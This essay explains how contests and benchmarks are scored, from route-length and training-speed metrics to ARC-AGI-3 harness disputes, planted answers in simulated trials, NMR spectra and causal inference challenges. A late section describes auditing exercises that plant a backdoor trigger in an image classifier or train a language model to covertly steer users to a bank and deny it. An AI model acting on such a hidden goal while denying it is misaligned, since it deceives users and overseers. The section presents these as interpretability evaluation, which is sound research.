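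Programming contests for people can be more lenient about wrong answers, because the judges catch a wrong program before anyone relies on it. Under the rules of the Universal Cup, a team's score is the number of problems it solves, and each rejected attempt at a problem it eventually solves adds 20 minutes to its time penalty. Wrong attempts at a problem the team never solves add no penalty, so the team loses only the time it spent on them.

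### Weighting success by the length of the route

In the contests above, an entry's effort is its running time. For a robot that has to find its way to a goal, the obvious measure is distance. Researchers in navigation often use success weighted by path length, or SPL. For $N$ attempts,

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\,\ell_i)},$$

where $S_i$ is 1 if the robot reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest possible route, and $p_i$ is the length of the route it took. A robot that walks 20 m to a goal 10 m away earns 0.5 for that attempt. If it takes the shortest route it earns 1, and if it never arrives it earns 0.

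Because SPL multiplies success by efficiency, very different robots can get the same score. A robot that reaches every goal but always travels twice as far as necessary scores 0.5, and so does one that reaches only half the goals but always takes the shortest route. A hospital that wants a robot to deliver medicines would much prefer the first, and the organisers can show this difference by reporting the success rate next to SPL.

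The shortest route is also a demanding standard for a robot that has never seen the building. The organisers know the route from the map, but the robot may have to look into three rooms before it finds the kitchen. Even an excellent searcher will then score well below 1, and nobody knows what the best achievable score is. SPL also gives no partial credit. A robot scores zero whether it stops outside the right door, correctly reports that a locked door makes the goal unreachable, or never moves. Collisions and time spent standing still don't affect the score unless the organisers add a rule about them.

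### Accuracy, running time and a fixed target

An algorithm either reaches a goal or doesn't, but on many optimisation problems its answer improves steadily as it runs. Benchopt, the comparison tool that Donoho cites, therefore measures each algorithm's accuracy after successive amounts of running time, which gives a curve instead of a single number.

The curves can cross. Suppose algorithm A comes within 1% of the best solution in 2 seconds but takes 100 seconds to come within 0.001%, while algorithm B takes 10 seconds to come within 1% and 20 to come within 0.001%. A is the better choice for a rough answer and B for a precise one. A researcher choosing an algorithm can see this from the curves, but contest organisers need a ranking, so they have to fix either the time or the accuracy. If nobody knows the best solution, they can only measure accuracy against the best one found so far, and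 an entry can look nearly perfect because all its rivals stopped improving at about the same point.

AlgoPerf, a contest for training algorithms, fixes the accuracy an entry must reach and measures how long it takes to get there. Training algorithms are the procedures that adjust a neural network's internal numbers until it does its task well. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which introduced the contest, argues that progress had stalled because researchers had no convincing way to compare these algorithms. The contest has several workloads, each with a particular network, dataset, target and time limit, and all entries are timed on the same hardware. An entry that doesn't reach the target within the limit gets an infinite time for that workload.

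*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first contest, held in 2024. The contest had eight workloads and 18 submissions, under two sets of rules. Under the first, the organisers tried five settings from a range the entrant had specified and kept the fastest run. They did this five times and took the median. Under the second, the algorithm received no outside tuning.

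To turn eight times into one score, AlgoPerf uses performance profiles. Write $t_{s,w}$ for the time submission $s$ takes on workload $w$. The profile $\rho_s(\tau)$ is the share of workloads on which $s$ takes no more than $\tau$ times as long as the fastest submission. The score is the area under this curve from $\tau = 1$ up to a maximum, divided by the width of that range:

$$B_s = \frac{1}{\tau_{\max}-1}\int_1^{\tau_{\max}} \rho_s(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

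With $\tau_{\max} = 4$, the cut-off in the 2024 contest, an entry that takes $r$ times as long as the fastest on a workload scores $(4-r)/3$ on it, or 0 if $r$ is above 4. The overall score is the average across workloads. Suppose there are four workloads. Entry A is the fastest on three and fails on the fourth, so it scores 0.75. Entry B takes 1.5 times as long as A on those three and is the fastest on the fourth, so it scores (3 × 0.833 + 1) / 4, or about 0.88, and wins.

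In the real contest, Distributed Shampoo won under the first set of rules because it reached the target on seven of the eight workloads. It was the fastest on only two, and on another it took more than twice as long as the fastest submission. On average it trained networks about 28% faster than the organisers' baseline. Schedule Free AdamW won under the second set of rules. It was about 8% faster than the baseline for that set and was the only entry to beat it.

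Kasimbeg and colleagues also ranked the submissions by average speed-up. This measure is easier to understand but penalizes failure only weakly, because they had to treat a failed run as if it had succeeded just after the time limit. One submission ranked third by this measure despite getting a valid time on only four workloads.

An entry's score under a performance profile depends on its rivals, as it did under the old purse scheme. A made-up case with two workloads shows what this can do:

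| Entry | Workload 1 | Workload 2 | Score without C | Score with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 hours | 15 hours | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| B | 14 hours | 10 hours | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| C | 5 hours | fails | – | 0.50 |

B leads A until C enters. C's fast time on workload 1 lowers the scores of both A and B, but it lowers B's more, so A moves ahead although neither entry has changed. An organiser can avoid this by measuring all entries against a fixed baseline, but the score then becomes less informative as entries get further ahead of that baseline.

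With a fixed target, much as with the time limit in PAR-2, a small difference in performance can cause a large difference in score. On a workload called ResNet, only one submission reached the target reliably. Two others and the baseline reached it in at least one of their five repetitions and fell just short in the rest, and all three received an infinite time. The scoring also doesn't reward an algorithm that would train a more accurate network if it ran a little longer.

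To guard against entries that fit the known workloads too closely, AlgoPerf also runs altered versions that the entrants haven't seen. An entry that does badly on an altered version loses its credit for the original. Under the first set of rules, Schedule Free AdamW reached the target on one workload in 29% of the time allowed but got no credit for it, because on the altered version it took more than four times as long as the fastest entry. According to MLCommons, the consortium behind the contest, an entry could win money only if at least one other submission, from a team unconnected with the contest's chairs, also beat a baseline. The $25,000 prize under the first set of rules met this condition.

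Timing submissions fairly takes a lot of computing time. Scoring the 18 submissions took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight graphics processors each, equivalent to running one machine for more than five years. In any contest of this kind, a fault in the timing code can also make an entry appear fast.

### ARC-AGI-3: counting actions against people

SPL compares an entry with the best possible route, and AlgoPerf compares it with the fastest rival. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, compares it with people. (METR's time horizons also use people as the yardstick, but they measure how long a task takes a person.)

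Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player has a few keys and can sometimes select a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it, over at least six levels that build on one another. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the design, defines intelligence as efficiency in learning something new and measures it by the number of actions a player needs in a game it has never seen. This measure was meant to penalise programs that try everything until something works.

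The organisers first tested about 500 members of the public. For each level, the human baseline $h$ is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. If an AI system completes the level in $a$ actions, its score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

up to a maximum of 115%. A level it doesn't complete scores zero. The game score gives later levels more weight, and the final score is the average over all the games.

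The square penalizes wasted actions heavily. If the baseline is 20 actions, a system that needs 40 scores 25% for the level, where a formula like SPL would give it 50%. At 200 actions it scores 1%. The best AI systems scored below 1% when the games came out, but one can't tell from that score alone whether they completed almost nothing or completed a good deal very wastefully.

It can also rank entries in an odd order. Suppose a game has six levels, weighted 1 to 6 in order. One system completes the first three levels as efficiently as a person, then gets stuck and scores 6/21, or 29%. Another completes all six levels but needs twice as many actions as a person, and scores 25%. Most people would say that the second system understood the game better. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the penalty also applies to exploratory actions, which a player without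 instructions has to take.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can reason for hours or run a simulation before each move without losing points. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model's best result, in September 2026, came from a run that cost $18,817. That test set has 55 games, according to *Schema* (2026), which describes the benchmark, so the run cost about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 a game before bonuses. It publishes the cost of each run next to the score, but the cost doesn't affect the ranking.

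The median excludes players who gave up on a level, so on the hardest levels the baseline probably reflects people who are better than average at such puzzles. That makes it more impressive that Astra, in its strongest setting, used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize takes this result as a reason to count actions as well as completed levels. But it also found that once the leading models understand how a game works, they generally play about as efficiently as people. If so, a plain count of completed levels might rank these models similarly, and the squared term would mostly separate them from programs that search blindly.

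To check how well random play could do, the organisers let a program press keys at random for up to a million steps per game and required that it complete no level after the first, which is intentionally easy. This is a good example of a control entry, and it took little time because the games run at about 1,000 frames a second.

### Why one model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

To play a game, a language model needs a harness, which is software that shows it each frame, passes on its moves and controls what information is available to it from earlier turns. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's internal reasoning between turns, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

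ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it moves:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
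| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two headline figures come from different rows, but the gap is large in every row. The model scored higher in the Provider Adapter with effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting. It seems that in the Standard harness the model often had to work out again what it had already understood, and that its notes were a poor substitute for its own reasoning.

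In July, before Astra, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already objected that the official harness made an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, look much weaker than it was. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol completed all six levels with retained reasoning and condensed conversations.

OpenAI has a point, because people who play the games remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and customers can use the model with these features switched on. If the goal is to test whether a system can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person, a harness that discards the system's reasoning after each move also tests how well the system writes notes to itself.

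ARC Prize defends the Standard harness on two grounds. The harness gives every company's model the same minimal conditions, so the scores are comparable, and ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The first reason seems stronger to me.

Each company designs its own memory features, so differences in Provider Adapter scores partly reflect differences in that software. The second is a belief about what general intelligence requires, which the games can't test.

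At launch, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the top of the benchmark with 99.9%. Many reports compared this with Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's came from the other one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the news site's own coverage made this comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain over Sol. The 99.9% is good evidence of what Astra can do with its usual memory. ARC Prize now publishes both results, with labels, and says that it doesn't claim Astra is a general intelligence.

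Strands Agents, which makes another harness, claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it, compared with an official score of 30.16%. ARC Prize runs the 55 semi-private games itself, so the claimed score presumably comes from the 25 public games, which developers can study beforehand. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run its own code. For a maze game with moving guards, Astra built a route planner and a program to predict the patrols. Writing and running this code didn't count as actions, and the human players had no such tools. An organiser who allowed them would have to test people again with the same tools or stop comparing scores with the human baseline.

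## Planting a known answer when the real one is unknown

A script can check whether a formula is true or a maze is solved, but not whether a drug works better for patients with a certain gene. Organisers can plant an answer by simulating data from a clinical trial in which the gene matters. They then know what contestants should find, so a script can score the entries.

The method takes five steps:

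1. Choose a system. The organisers can simulate one from scratch, or take real data or a working program and alter it.
2. Decide what to hide, and record exactly where it is and how large it is.
3. Plant it and confirm that it is there. In a small simulated trial, chance alone can wipe out the effect of the gene.
4. Give contestants the system without the recipe, and mix in some systems with nothing hidden in them.
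5. Compare each team's findings with the record.

The last step needs more than a count of correct finds. Suppose the organisers hide 20 weak signals in a long recording. Team A reports 18 signals, of which 16 are planted ones. Team B reports 50 and finds 19 of the 20. Precision is the share of a team's reports that are right, and recall is the share of the planted items that it found. Write $TP$ for correct reports, $FP$ for false ones and $FN$ for planted items the team missed:

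$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

| Team | Correct | False | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 2 | 4 | 89% | 80% |
| B | 19 | 31 | 1 | 38% | 95% |

If the organisers want one number, they can use the F-score, in which $\beta$ sets how much recall matters compared with precision:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{(1+\beta^2)\,TP + \beta^2 FN + FP}.$$

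With $\beta = 1$, A scores 0.84 and B scores 0.54, but with $\beta = 3$, B wins by 0.83 to 0.81. Someone who can check each report in a minute may well prefer B's list, while someone who needs a month of laboratory work for each report would prefer A's.

The organisers must also define what counts as a match. A team will rarely place a signal at exactly the right instant, so the rules need a tolerance, but a loose one rewards lucky guesses. Each planted item should match at most one report, or a team could file ten reports around one signal and get credit for all of them. The rules also need to cover recordings with nothing hidden in them, because recall is undefined there and only false reports can be scored.

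### Subgroups of patients in simulated trials

A drug trial measures the average effect on everyone who took part. Doctors also want to know whether some groups of patients benefit more than others, but searching for these groups easily turns up false ones. If a statistician tests 40 irrelevant patient characteristics, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, about two will look important by chance. The statistician can't tell from the real trial which findings are false.

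Stephen Ruberg and his co-authors built a challenge around this problem, with support from the drug company Eli Lilly. As Donoho describes it, they wrote many models of how patients respond to treatment, kept the details secret, and used the models to generate synthetic trial data. More than 100 competitors entered through InnoCentive, a platform for prize contests. First prize was $30,000 and second prize was $15,000.

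The metrics included how well an entry identified the true groups. A machine learning contest would normally score the same data on how well entries predicted patients' outcomes instead. Suppose older patients do worse whether or not they take the drug. An entry could then use age to predict outcomes well without having learned anything about who benefits from the drug. Statisticians call such a variable prognostic, and they reserve "predictive" for a variable that changes how much the treatment helps. Ruberg and his co-authors knew which variables were which because they had written the models.

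In 2026, the German Association for Medical Informatics, Biometry and Epidemiology (GMDS) ran a competition on the same problem that split "find the subgroup" into five separate tasks. Teams could choose among the tasks and were given 30 simulated datasets, each resembling a randomised trial. The table lists the official scores. Its last column uses invented numbers to show what an entry with no skill could get.

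| Task | Score | An entry with no skill |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether any subgroup exists | Share of trials judged correctly | If 24 of the 30 trials contain one, "yes" every time earns 80% |
| Classify each variable as prognostic, predictive, both or neither | Share classified correctly, plus 0.25 for the exact set of predictive variables | If 36 of 40 variables are irrelevant, "neither" every time earns 90% |
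| Assign each patient to the subgroup or the rest | Share of patients assigned correctly | If the subgroup holds 20% of patients, leaving it empty earns 80% |
| Estimate the subgroup's share of all patients | Average difference from the true share | If the differences keep their signs, guesses that are too high and too low cancel out |
| Estimate the effect of treatment in each group | Average root mean square error | Giving the trial's overall effect for both groups does well wherever the groups hardly differ |

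The first task is easy to overlook but may be the most useful of the five. If every dataset in a contest contains a subgroup, the scoring never penalizes a method that always reports one, and such a method would do harm in a real trial.

The bonus in the second task partly fixes the score for variables. An entry with "neither" marked for every variable can't earn it in a trial with predictive variables, while a perfect entry gets 1.25. But an entry that correctly identifies one of two predictive variables scores only slightly above one that identifies none. Precision and recall for the predictive variables would show the difference clearly, since the all-"neither" entry has a recall of zero.

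A team needed to analyse only 80% of the datasets to be rated on a task. If its rating was the average over the datasets it had analysed, it could skip the six hardest. The organisers could prevent this by giving a skipped dataset the score of an entry with no skill.

Some of the other rules are worth copying. GMDS had no leaderboard during the contest and scored only each team's last submission, so nobody could work out the hidden answers by submitting variations and watching the score change. A team whose methods disagreed had to choose one answer per dataset, as a drug developer would. GMDS also promised to publish the code that generated the data after the contest ended.

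### NUScon: artificial peaks in real spectra

Chemists use nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy to learn how a molecule is built. An instrument records radio signals from the atoms of a sample in a strong magnetic field, and software turns the recording into a spectrum of peaks whose positions depend on each atom's surroundings. A detailed spectrum of a protein can require a very long series of measurements. With nonuniform sampling, chemists take only some of them, and software reconstructs the rest.

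Many programs reconstruct spectra from nonuniformly sampled measurements, and small differences between them can change the result. *NUScon* (Pustovalova, Delaglio and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest to compare them. Pustovalova and colleagues decided against scoring entries by their match to the spectrum that the standard method, the Fourier transform, produces from the full set of measurements. People use nonuniform sampling partly to get better spectra than the standard method gives, so an entry that improved on that spectrum would have lost points for differing from it.

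So they planted peaks of their own. The procedure, as they ran it for one experiment in the first round, went like this:

- They took an unpublished experiment with every measurement present, computed its spectrum and located the 256 largest peaks.
- They marked the empty regions. A point counted as empty if there was no substantial signal within two typical peak widths of it. The average intensity around it had to be below 1.15 times the estimated noise, and no single point could exceed five times the noise.
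- They generated artificial peaks in these regions and added the corresponding signals to the raw recording, not to the finished spectrum.
- They removed part of the measurements and gave the remainder to the contestants' programs.
- They compared the peaks in each reconstructed spectrum with the ones they had planted.

Using a real experiment matters because reconstruction gets harder as the spectrum gets more crowded. A method that recovers ten artificial peaks from an otherwise blank spectrum might fail when it must also reconstruct hundreds of real peaks from the same few measurements. Pustovalova and colleagues also tried to make the artificial peaks look natural. They planted them in pairs, as real peaks usually appear in this type of experiment, and varied their width and phase at random. The planted peaks could also share a coordinate with real peaks elsewhere.

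The organisers knew the position, intensity and width of each planted peak. They could have combined the errors in all three, but users care about some more than others. Many chemists only need to know that a peak exists and where it is, and they routinely process spectra in ways that change its shape. The planning committee agreed that the most important property was that real peaks should be detectable. Detectability is hard to measure on its own, because a program has to pick out the peaks before they can be counted, and a poor peak-picker could make a good reconstruction look bad.

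Later work on a related technique supports keeping the measures separate. *Non‐Uniform Sampling for Quantitative NOESY* compared schemes for choosing which measurements to take to find the distances between hydrogen atoms. It counted the reliable distances in each spectrum, counted those that differed significantly from the fully sampled spectrum, and averaged the deviations. The three results were only loosely related, and the scheme with the smallest average deviation did not necessarily keep the most distances. No single scheme is likely to be best on all three measures.

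NUScon had completed two rounds by 2021, and the organisers awarded several thousand dollars in prizes at a conference for NMR researchers. Donoho believes that the contest led more chemists to adopt nonuniform sampling, which can greatly shorten an experiment. He co-wrote the NUScon paper, so his view is not independent.

Peaks planted only in empty regions have no real neighbours, so they can't test whether a method separates peaks that lie close together, which is one reason to use nonuniform sampling. Planting in real data also makes precision harder to compute. If an entry reports a peak that nobody planted and that the full spectrum doesn't show, the peak is probably an artefact of the reconstruction. But it could be a weak real peak that the standard method missed, in which case the entry deserves credit.

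### The Atlantic contests on cause and effect

Researchers often have to estimate a treatment's effect from records of what people happened to do, rather than from an experiment. If sicker patients get a drug more often, the drug can look harmful even when it helps. Severity is then a confounder, meaning it influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare. Statisticians have many methods of adjusting for confounders, but ordinary records can't show which one comes closest to the true effect.

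The Atlantic Causal Inference Conference began running contests on this problem in 2016, using simulated data. Hernán (2019) describes the first in *Comment*. Contestants had to estimate how much low birth weight affected the later IQ of the children who had it. The organisers wrote 77 scenarios, which differed in features such as the size of the effect, how much it varied between children, and how complicated the relationships between variables were. Each dataset had 4,802 children and 58 background variables, only some of which were confounders. Contestants could analyse the data themselves or submit a program for the organisers to run.

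*Automated Predictive Evaluation of Causal Inference Competitions* (Yao, 2019) reports that the organisers compared 30 methods and that none beat all the others everywhere. The best on average seems to have been BART (Bayesian additive regression trees), which predicts the outcome by adding up many small decision trees. Stacking, which combines the predictions of several methods, came next. Hernán reports the same pattern more generally, with methods that modelled the outcome flexibly doing best. Methods that modelled only who received the treatment were at a disadvantage because they adjusted for variables that had nothing to do with IQ, which made their estimates less precise.

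The scoring becomes clearer in the framework that the organisers chose for the 2018 contest, which Shimoni, Yanover and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmarking Framework for Performance-Evaluation of Causal Inference Analysis*, set out. They started from 100,000 real records of births and simulated only the treatment and its results. For each person they generated two outcomes, one with treatment and one without, and showed contestants just the one that matched the simulated treatment. Let $e_j$ be the true average effect in dataset $j$, $\hat{e}_j$ a contestant's estimate, and $l_j$ and $r_j$ the ends of the contestant's 95% interval, the range that should contain the true effect 95% of the time. Over $m$ datasets,

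$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j (\hat{e}_j - e_j), \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_j (\hat{e}_j - e_j)^2},$$

and coverage is the share of datasets in which $l_j \le e_j \le r_j$. A made-up example, with a true effect of 5 in each of four datasets, shows why one of these measures isn't enough:

| Entry | Estimates | Interval around each estimate | Bias | RMSE | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
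| A | 3, 7, 3, 7 | ±3 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 6 | ±0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Control entry | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Infinitely wide | −5 | 5 | 100% |

A has no bias because its errors cancel, though every estimate is off by 2. B is closer each time, but its intervals are far too narrow. The control entry has perfect coverage, but its intervals are too wide to be useful. Shimoni and colleagues point out that coverage can be gamed this way, so they also score the width of the intervals relative to the size of the effect.

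Their main score divides each error by the true effect, so that an error of 2 counts for less when the effect is 10 than when it is 3:

$$\text{normalised RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_j \left(1 - \frac{\hat{e}_j}{e_j}\right)^2}.$$

This score works badly for small effects. An estimate of 8 for a true effect of 10 adds 0.04 to the sum, while an estimate of 0.3 for a true effect of 0.1 adds 4, even though its absolute error is 0.2 rather than 2. To avoid dividing by zero when there is no true effect, Shimoni and colleagues add $10^{-7}$ to both the estimate and the true effect. An estimate of 0.1 then adds about $10^{12}$, enough for one such dataset to determine the result of the contest. They recognise that the score may be too harsh here and also report the ordinary RMSE. An organiser who wants to include treatments that do nothing, as a fair contest should, would do better to rank by the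 ordinary RMSE.

Another measure from Shimoni and colleagues shows why organisers should test a formula on an entry whose quality they know. It averages the ratio of the error, $|\hat{e}_j - e_j|$, to the width of the interval, $r_j - l_j$. They expect this to approach 0.95 for reliable 95% intervals. But if the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average error is about $0.80\sigma$ and a correct interval is about $3.92\sigma$ wide, so the ratio is about 0.20. An entry with correct intervals would look unreliable by their standard, and simulating one would have revealed the problem in a few minutes.

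For the 2022 contest of the conference, by then renamed the American Causal Inference Conference, a team at the research firm Mathematica generated thousands of datasets that resembled evaluations of social policies.

### What the organisers of a causal contest settle in advance

Hernán, an epidemiologist, admired the 2016 contest but thought people who study real treatments could learn only a limited amount from it. Before they estimate an effect, they have to decide which variables to use and whether the data can answer the question at all, which requires knowing the subject. The organisers had settled three such questions before the contest began.

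Adjusting for a confounder removes bias, but adjusting for some other variables adds it. If low birth weight harms a child's health and poor health lowers IQ, then adjusting for health hides part of low birth weight's effect on IQ. The contest did not test whether teams could spot such variables, because it contained none that would bias a large study if a team adjusted for them.

The contest also gave teams every confounder. Hernán imagines a case in which a harmful event in the womb affects both birth weight and IQ, but birth weight itself has no effect on IQ. If the data contain no record of that event, every method will find an effect of birth weight that doesn't exist.

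Finally, the contest assumed that the way children were selected into the data introduced no bias. Suppose the organisers had dropped children without an IQ score and not disclosed it, and that low-birth-weight children and the children of mothers with certain IQs were more likely to lack one. The remaining children would give a distorted picture, and no method of analysis could detect the distortion from the data.

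Hernán accepts that the organisers had little choice. The data look the same whether a variable reduces bias or adds to it, so including both kinds would teach little in a contest between methods of data analysis. He compares a researcher who seeks practical advice from such a contest to the farmer in an old joke, who asks a theoretician how to get more milk and receives a solution that works only for a spherical cow in a vacuum.

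Yao works through a reasonable reply in a blog post. If an important confounder is missing, all the methods still use the same data and so have the same hidden bias, and comparing them without the confounder seems fair. Yao began with doubts about scoring causal methods this way and ended up nearly convinced that it was equivalent to scoring prediction, up to a constant that is the same for every method.

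A constant bias can still change the ranking. Suppose method A's estimates are 1 too low on average and method B's are 0.5 too high, so B wins the contest. If a missing confounder raises every estimate by 1, A is right on average and B is 1.5 too high. The reply also assumes that everyone adjusts for the same variables. In practice, a team that knows the subject will choose them better than one that doesn't, and Hernán says the contest leaves out that skill.

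Organisers could test some of this skill by planting the knowledge teams need along with the answer. They could include a variable that biases the estimate if a team adjusts for it, and describe when and how each variable was measured. A team that read the description would see that the variable came after the treatment and leave it out. The ranking would then reflect the analysts' skill as well as their methods, so a good analyst with a mediocre method might win. That is a drawback for a statistician choosing software, but less of one for a health agency choosing whom to hire.

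The choice of scenarios also favours some methods. The treatment in 2016, low birth weight, was fixed for each child, but many real treatments change over time in response to how the patient is doing. Hernán expects that a contest with such treatments would favour a family of methods designed for them over many of the 2016 entrants. BART's success is therefore good evidence about one-off treatments with all the confounders recorded, but weak evidence about anything else.

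### Faults and goals trained into AI models

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside an AI model and why it produces its outputs. As with the misread 7, nobody has a list of true explanations. Researchers can create a known answer by training a fault into a model. For example, they can take a program that labels photographs and train it further on pictures with a small green sticker in the corner, all labelled "bus". The program still labels ordinary photographs correctly, but it labels anything with the sticker as a bus. Contestants get the program and must work out what triggers the fault.

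An auditing exercise applies the same idea to language models. The organisers might train a model to steer users towards one fictional bank, then train it to deny this when asked. Each team investigates the model and reports its best guess at the hidden goal.

The scoring depends on the form of the answer. If teams choose from a list of eight possible triggers, a script can mark the answers, and random guessing scores 12.5% on average. But the list also makes the task much easier than a real investigation, where nobody narrows the problem down to eight possibilities first. If teams write their answers freely, somebody has to decide whether "it promotes financial products" is close enough to "it promotes this bank". The organisers can make that judgement less arbitrary by splitting the planted goal into parts before the contest, such as the subject, the direction of the bias and the circumstances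 in which it appears, and giving credit for each.

A team's access matters as much as its skill. Some teams may only be able to question the model, while others can also read its internal numbers or search its training data. A team that finds the bank's name in the training data has solved the exercise without explaining anything about the model's internals. If the aim is to improve interpretability, the organisers should withhold the training data or score that route separately. It also makes sense to run a comparison group that can only question the model. If that group finds the goal just as often, the exercise provides no evidence that the interpretability tools helped.

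Before the contest, the organisers need to confirm that the model has acquired the fault. They can test the sticker on new photographs and check that similar stickers in other colours have no effect. The second check matters because a model trained to respond to green stickers may respond to any bright patch. If it does, the answer key is wrong, because a team that answers "any bright patch" is right.

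The set should also include a few models with no planted fault, given harmless extra training of about the same length as the training that planted the faults. Without that training, a team could pick out the faulty models by comparing each model with its publicly available original to see which had changed. Even the models with no planted fault will have natural flaws. Reporting one would count as a false report under the answer key, so somebody should check unexpected findings by hand before taking points off.

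With a planted fault, a team has one fact to recover. Some researchers plant an entire mechanism and score how much of it teams reconstruct. This practice belongs with tests of what people can predict from an explanation.

### A checklist from a data-analysis game

D&D.Sci is a series of games on the discussion forum LessWrong. Whoever runs a game invents a small world with hidden rules, generates a dataset from those rules, and asks the players to make a decision, for instance which three of twenty items to choose. Players analyse the data, post their choices, and later learn the rules. The people who design these games have had to think about many of the same problems as contest organisers, and their advice shortens to a useful checklist:

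- **Make the goal plain.** Players may be confused about how to reach it, but never about what it is, and a better decision should always get a better score.
- **Let people score themselves later.** Anyone who finds the game years afterwards should still be able to play and check the result.
- **Leave work for after the prediction.** A player who trains a standard model and copies its output should not get the best score.
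- **Prevent simple look-ups.** If the data contain many rows identical to the player's situation, the player can just average them. A few columns with continuous values prevent this.
- **Make luck unlikely to win.** Picking the best of six options succeeds by chance one time in six. Picking the best three of twenty succeeds one time in 1,140.
- **Supply plenty of data.** For 5 to 20 columns, a dataset should have tens or hundreds of thousands of rows, as long as ordinary software can still open it.
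- **Keep the data fairly clean.** Players should spend their time on reasoning and not on repairing columns.
- **Base the problem on something real.** The designer should have met it, expect to meet it, or at least be curious about it.
- **Allow enough time.** Ten days is the minimum, even though a shorter deadline would produce a livelier discussion.

Plentiful, clean data make for a good competition, but real trials are often small and their records often contain errors. A method that wins on 100,000 clean rows may not be the best one for 300 messy rows, so an organiser who wants to know how methods cope with real records should include both kinds of dataset.

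### Whether planted facts resemble natural ones

The main weakness of this method is that contestants may learn to find the kinds of effect that organisers plant. A planted effect can be larger or more regular than a natural one, and somebody always chose its form in advance. A reader raised this problem in a comment on *Welcome to the American Causal Inference Conference 2022 Data Challenge!*, the post announcing the 2022 causal contest. The reader asked how anyone could know that the winners hadn't just figured out how the organisers think. The blogger replied that the organisers would probably release the details after the contest, and that critics could then publish any problems they found.

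Publication helps the next contest more than the current one. Varying the recipe is a more direct answer. The 77 scenarios of 2016 made it hard to win by guessing one of them, and in the 2018 framework a program drew the relationships between variables at random. Variation protects against a method that suits only one recipe, but not against something missing from all of them, such as Hernán's three questions. For example, adding more datasets that include every confounder doesn't test how methods handle missing ones.

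Planting a known answer in real data, as NUScon did, addresses a different part of the complaint. The background's crowding and noise are real, although the planted item still depends on what the organisers imagined. Shimoni and colleagues similarly combined real birth records with a treatment effect that follows a formula.

Organisers can measure how easily planted items can be told apart from natural ones in their own contest by mixing the two and asking an expert, or a simple program, to sort them. If the expert does clearly better than chance, contestants can too, and some will search for signs of planting instead of the target. The random widths and phases in NUScon make planted items harder to spot.

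A more informative check uses natural items that researchers have already confirmed by other means. Suppose a method recovers 90% of the planted peaks but only 60% of confirmed natural peaks of the same height. The planted peaks are then easier to find, and 90% overstates the method's success rate on natural ones. The ranking of methods may still be sound if every method loses about 30 points, but not if one loses 10 and another loses 50. Confirmed natural items tend to be the ones that were easy to confirm, so even the scores on them are probably slightly too high.

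If there are no confirmed natural items, the organisers can at least rank the entries separately under each recipe and compare the rankings. When the same methods lead under very different recipes, there is some reason to expect them to lead on natural data too. When the order changes between recipes, the overall winner depends on how many datasets the organisers generated from each, so they should publish the separate rankings and not name a single winner.

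Organisers can sometimes run a challenge without planting an answer. A drug company with several finished trials and one still running can ask teams to choose a subgroup from the finished trials, then check how that subgroup does when the last trial's results arrive. All the patients are real, but the company has no known right answer to score against, because a subgroup may do well in one new trial by luck.

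## Scoring an output by testing what follows from it

A drug company can check a proposed subgroup against a new trial without knowing the true subgroup. The proposal only has to imply something the trial could contradict, such as "these patients will gain more from the drug than the others".

A contest can work the same way. Entrants submit a causal claim or an explanation. The organisers use a rule fixed in advance to derive from it what should happen in an experiment the entrants haven't seen, then compare this with the actual result.

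### HPN-DREAM: causal graphs and an unseen drug

Cells respond to their surroundings through chains of proteins that act on one another. Biologists draw these chains as a graph, in which an arrow from A to B means that blocking A can change the amount of B. Nobody has the complete true graph for a cancer cell, and it may differ between kinds of cell. In 2013 DREAM, a long-running series of contests in computational biology, ran a contest called HPN-DREAM that asked teams to work out such graphs from data. *Inferring causal molecular networks* (Hill, Heiser and colleagues, 2016) describes the contest.

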